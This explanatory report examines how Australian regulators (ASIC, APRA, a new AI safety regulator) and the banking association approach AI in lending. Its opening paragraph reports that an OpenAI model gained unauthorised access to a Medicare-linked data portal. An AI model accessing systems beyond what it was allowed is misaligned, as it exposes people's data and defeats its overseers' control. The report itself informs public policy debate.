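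The government then went further in response to a security breach. In September OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review, and a joint parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, also examined the breach. On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee called for independent experts inside leading AI companies, and for security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

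On 10 November Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator to enforce standards for all frontier AI companies (those developing the most advanced models) operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. According to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), one recommendation was to create a criminal offence for companies that create a model and do not take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm.

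The 2024 guardrails would have applied to any organisation that deployed AI in a high-risk setting, which probably included a bank with a lending model. The 2026 safety standards would instead apply to the model's developer. Independent evaluations could help a bank by giving it better information about the products it buys, but they may be of little use in lending, because a test of whether a model can break into a computer system would not show whether it treats self-employed applicants fairly.

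The parliamentary committee completed its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that they included a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, payment for creators whose work trains models, and earlier consultation with workers before an employer introduces AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also supported reserving computing capacity for domestic use. By early December the government had not made any of this law.

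### Has the ABA's position moved?

The ABA made a submission to that committee. Its members' register lists the submission under 23 September 2026. In the public summary of the submission, the ABA asked for a policy and regulatory framework that would give businesses "the confidence to invest, innovate and deploy AI at scale". It also wanted Australia to keep its capacity to use AI in the national interest.

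The ABA's tone is more assured than in 2023, when it said it was still developing its understanding of AI's uses and how to govern them. Three years later, it asked for conditions that would let companies use AI widely. This probably reflects greater experience with AI. The change is more in confidence than in regulatory policy, since the summary leaves open whether the framework needs a new law.

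The ABA's other work in 2026 gives some indication of its preferences. In July it told a Senate inquiry into productivity that criminals were using AI to commit home loan fraud. Shteyman's *'Win-win': quick fix to stamp out AI-fuelled loan fraud* reported that the ABA proposed letting banks check applications against secure tax office data through the consumer data right, a scheme for sharing customers' data. Current rules did not allow the tax office to share that information. The ABA was asking the government to change an existing restriction to address a risk from AI, much as it had asked in 2022 for amendments to laws that held back automation.

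In August the ABA also objected to parts of APRA's draft governance standard. It supported the aims but said the draft was too prescriptive in places and might limit banks' flexibility in achieving the desired outcomes. The standard is not specifically about AI, but the argument is consistent with the ABA's earlier preference for rules about outcomes. Together, these examples make it more likely that the ABA still favours adapting existing law. They do not show whether it would support the new AI safety regulator, which Albanese announced after the ABA made its submission.

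## Have existing rules been enough for AI in banks?

Existing rules gave regulators enough power to examine banks' use of AI and demand improvements, but did not lead every firm to manage its AI well. ASIC reviewed 23 licensed financial firms for *Beware the gap* (2024) and found that some were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls. APRA reported the same problem more broadly in 2026, after examining a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds. Neither regulator measured how many customers AI had harmed.

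Rules can fall short in three ways: the law may not cover a harm, banks may not comply, or regulators may fail to detect and punish breaches. A gap in coverage requires new law, while poor compliance or weak detection may require clearer guidance, closer supervision or larger penalties.

### Does the law cover the harm?

ASIC considers its laws technology-neutral and broad. It says a bank may breach its duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly" if its model discriminates unfairly, or if the bank cannot explain the model's decisions. The bank remains responsible for work it outsources, and its directors' duty of care extends to AI. The law firm Thomsons added in *From awareness to action* that a bank whose chatbot recommends a product is giving financial advice and must follow the rules on advice.

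But ASIC did not consider this coverage complete. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its October submission on the government's proposal of the same name, ASIC acknowledged "likely gaps and uncertainties" in how existing laws prevent AI harms, particularly during a system's development, and supported binding guardrails for high-risk uses. One of its examples of high risk was credit scoring that unfairly discriminates and shuts people out of borrowing.

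ASIC also pointed out that several guardrails overlapped with financial firms' existing duties. For example, firms must already handle complaints and belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles disputes between firms and customers. In one respect the proposal was weaker than existing law, which bans misleading statements. It would have required organisations only to make "best efforts" to tell people how they use AI.

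Some risks are hard to address through duties on individual firms. If many firms rely on similar models or data, they may all make the same mistake at once. Each could reasonably rate its own system as low-risk while their combined behaviour destabilised a market. ASIC doubted that firms were always well placed to judge such effects and thought regulators would have to play an important role.

ASIC preferred putting the guardrails into existing regulatory frameworks and thought a framework law would give the most consistent baseline. It said a single AI Act would probably fix gaps in regulators' coverage, but a new regulator would add complexity. ASIC thus shared the ABA's preference for sector regulators, but it supported binding duties without first asking for the gap analysis the ABA wanted in 2022.

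Nine months later, ASIC was more cautious about new laws. Its then chair, Joe Longo, told the ABA's conference on 23 July 2025 that Australia "should not rush into more AI regulation". In the speech, *AI* (2025), Longo argued that narrowly targeted rules become harder to understand, follow and enforce. He accepted that new regulation might be necessary later, but wanted regulators to be "bolder and more imaginative" with their existing powers in the meantime. He did not say whether the gaps ASIC had acknowledged in 2024 had closed.

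### What ASIC found in 2024

For its 2024 review, ASIC asked 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice to list the AI systems they were using in December 2023 that affected consumers. They reported 624 uses, ranging from long-established statistical models to generative AI. ASIC also examined their policies and met 12 of the firms in June 2024.

ASIC chose firms for its review that it thought were likely to use AI, so its figures do not represent the whole industry. It did not publish separate results for banks. It relied on information from the firms and did not test whether individual models produced good results for customers.

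Most firms used AI fairly cautiously. Their models generally helped staff make decisions or sped up routine work, and few dealt directly with customers. ASIC found no examples of some worrying practices seen overseas, such as using social media activity to decide who gets credit. But generative AI made up 22% of the uses in development, compared with 5% of those in operation.

Firms' controls were less consistent:

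| Finding | Firms (out of 23) |
|---|---|
| Planned to increase their use of AI within a year | 14 |
| Had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or a related idea | 12 |
| Had written requirements or principles on telling consumers about AI | 10 |
| Had, or were setting up, a committee to oversee AI | 7 |
| Used AI significantly but had immature governance | 2 |
| Appeared to have specific arrangements for challenging AI results | 0 |

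The two firms with the most serious mismatch were relatively small, and neither used generative AI. ASIC was also concerned about what would happen as use grew. Of the 14 firms planning to expand their use of AI, 13 were improving their governance at the same time or planned to, and only one appeared to have improved it beforehand.

One lender's case closely resembles that of the self-employed woman whose loan application a model rejects. The lender used a model from an outside platform to predict whether applicants would default, and a poor score could contribute to a refusal. About ten months after launch, an internal report described the model as a "black box with no ability to explain the variables ...". The lender kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler one, and in that time would have struggled to tell an applicant why she had scored badly. The lender's general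 duties already applied, so this looks more like a failure to manage the model than a gap in the law, although ASIC did not publicly accuse the firm of a breach.

In another case, a firm found that its model underestimated the risk of a group of customers. It changed the settings, which raised the prices it offered them, even though some might have qualified for a lower price. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered its duty of fairness. A different lender with the same general duties acted very differently when its credit model produced unexpected scores. Its staff noticed the scores during weekly monitoring, found the cause and checked whether any customers had been harmed.

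Outside suppliers made compliance harder. They developed the models in 30% of uses, and 13 firms relied on them for at least half of their models. One firm could not identify the technique behind all of its models and said suppliers were reluctant to share details because of intellectual property. Its experience supports the ABA's 2022 concern about bargaining power. But another firm required proof of independent validation from its suppliers and tested their models itself, so the problem can sometimes be solved.

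### What APRA found in late 2025

On 30 April, APRA (2026) published its findings in a letter to all the institutions it supervises. It did not name the firms it had examined or say how many there were. All of those firms were adopting AI, and many were testing or introducing it in areas such as loan processing, fraud prevention and customer service.

APRA found that many boards were enthusiastic about AI's benefits but lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers on its risks. Some boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. Few firms monitored their models continuously, even though a model's accuracy can decline as conditions change. Many audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI. Some firms depended on a single provider for several uses, and few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. Many also relied on written policies, with no technical barriers, to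 stop staff using unapproved AI tools.

Most firms understood that existing prudential standards applied to AI, but few had put working governance in place to meet them. APRA criticised firms' tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which led them to overlook bias and changes in a model's behaviour. This complicates the case for technology-neutral rules, because the same duty may require quite different controls when a model makes the decision.

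APRA told boards to learn enough about AI to challenge managers effectively. They should also oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's appetite for risk, and set clear triggers for action when a system doesn't work as expected. Its expectations of executives were more detailed:

- keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, with someone accountable for each system throughout its life
- involve people in high-risk decisions
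- have a workable fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation
- map the whole AI supply chain, including the suppliers' own suppliers
- assess systems before launch and monitor them continuously afterwards.

These expectations add much new detail to duties under existing standards, which APRA described as "technology and vendor agnostic". In its media release, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". Its letter lacks the legal force of a prudential standard, but APRA warned of stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, for firms that failed to control AI risks. In *APRA's AI letter*, the lawyers Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) described the letter's expectations as the first AI-specific ones APRA had published for boards and executives.

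The ABA's chief executive, Simon Birmingham, responded to APRA's letter by saying that banks invested billions of dollars a year in security and were "well positioned to respond to emerging AI technologies", according to The Nightly's *Banks warned by Australian Prudential Regulation Authority to lift their game* (2026). His quoted remarks addressed cyber attacks, a large part of the letter, but not its criticism of boards and model monitoring.

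### Can regulators detect and punish failures?

Regulators cannot rely on complaints to reveal every failure. In its 2024 review, ASIC noted that some firms relied on customers or staff to correct a model's mistakes. These firms had not considered that a wrong result might lead a customer to abandon an application, in which case the bank might receive no complaint. Some firms also needed extra time to list their AI uses for ASIC, and one discovered models missing from its register.

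Longo told the ABA's conference that AI could, in theory, test regulators' ability to identify harms across the system. An ASIC review of mortgage offset accounts, which reduce the interest on a home loan, shows how harms can go unnoticed even without AI. Many failures involving these accounts went undetected until ASIC began its work, and banks reported very few of them during the review. One customer paid more than $3,500 in extra interest in just over a month. A subtle bias in a lending model could be harder to notice than an incorrect interest charge.

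Breaching general duties can lead to serious penalties once regulators find a problem. Thomsons cited FIIG Securities, a bond broker that received a $2.5 million penalty in 2026 for inadequate technological, financial and human resources. The case concerned cyber security, but the same licensing duties apply to a bank's use of AI. In 2023, ASIC said it had alleged in a case against the insurer IAG that an algorithm had harmed consumers. ASIC was therefore willing to sue over an algorithm without an AI law, though its allegation does not establish that existing law covered the harm.

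Cases of this kind against banks have been uncommon. Longo's successor, Sarah Court, told the ABA's conference in June 2026 that ASIC was "very rarely in court" with banks over a bold innovation. She said the cases were usually about basics, such as failing to pay promised interest or answer hardship requests on time (ASIC, 2026). This could mean that banks' AI has caused little serious harm, or that regulators have not yet found the harm it has caused.

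ASIC has since begun to look more closely at banks' use of AI. In its August corporate plan, ASIC (2026) undertook to monitor the risks to consumers from banks' growing use of AI, but acknowledged that it could not take enforcement action in every instance. The accompanying release mentioned customer-facing services. In September, ASIC announced a review of AI in banking focused on emerging uses, as iTnews reported in *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. In November, it included consumer harm from AI among its 2027 enforcement priorities, according to Martin (2026) in *Regulator puts bank cost-of-living misconduct atop 2027 priorities*.

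### Two readings of the findings

The regulators' work can support the case for sectoral regulation. Without an AI law, they obtained internal documents, identified specific weaknesses and told firms what to fix. When advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos made cyber attacks easier, they also responded faster than Parliament could probably have passed a law. ASIC followed APRA's April letter with its own on 8 May, and together they held nine roundtables in June and July, which more than 600 people attended by ASIC's count.

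The same findings could also mean that general duties left firms unsure what to do. During ASIC's 2024 review, firms asked how much AI a decision had to involve before they should disclose its use. APRA still found weak governance at some of the country's largest institutions about two years after the period ASIC studied. The two samples differed, so they do not show whether governance improved or worsened in between. But *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) describes a report by the Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney that also found governance lagging in financial services.

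Thomsons says technology-neutral regulation "declines to describe the bar" and leaves each firm to prove that it has cleared it. The regulators' letters partly solve this problem. Whether a firm took reasonable steps depends on what it knew or should have known, so after a public warning it can no longer easily claim that a risk was unforeseeable. ASIC's May letter also told firms not to "wait for perfect clarity", as the law firm Corrs reported in *AI governance*.

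The regulators responded quickly, which is good evidence that they could act under existing law. It is weaker evidence that existing law was sufficient, because they had to explain how old duties applied to AI and found that many firms had not worked this out. A detailed AI law might have clarified the duties sooner, but it would not have given boards technical knowledge or made vendors' models easier to understand. ASIC's review of banks could provide better evidence if it tests what happens to customers as well as what firms write in their policies.

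### Firms outside close supervision

These findings are limited evidence about businesses that regulators do not supervise, because APRA examined only large institutions and ASIC's 2024 review covered only licensed firms. Recamara (2026), in *AI bots now cold-calling Australians about their super, ASIC warns*, reported that ASIC released recordings in December 2026 of AI bots cold-calling people about their retirement savings. ASIC warned that AI allowed lead generators, which find potential customers for financial businesses, to reach far more people. In its corporate plan, ASIC had described unlicensed lead generation as misconduct outside the existing regulatory perimeter. Unlicensed callers have no prudential supervisor to question their boards or inspect their models, so ASIC must first find them and work out which laws apply.
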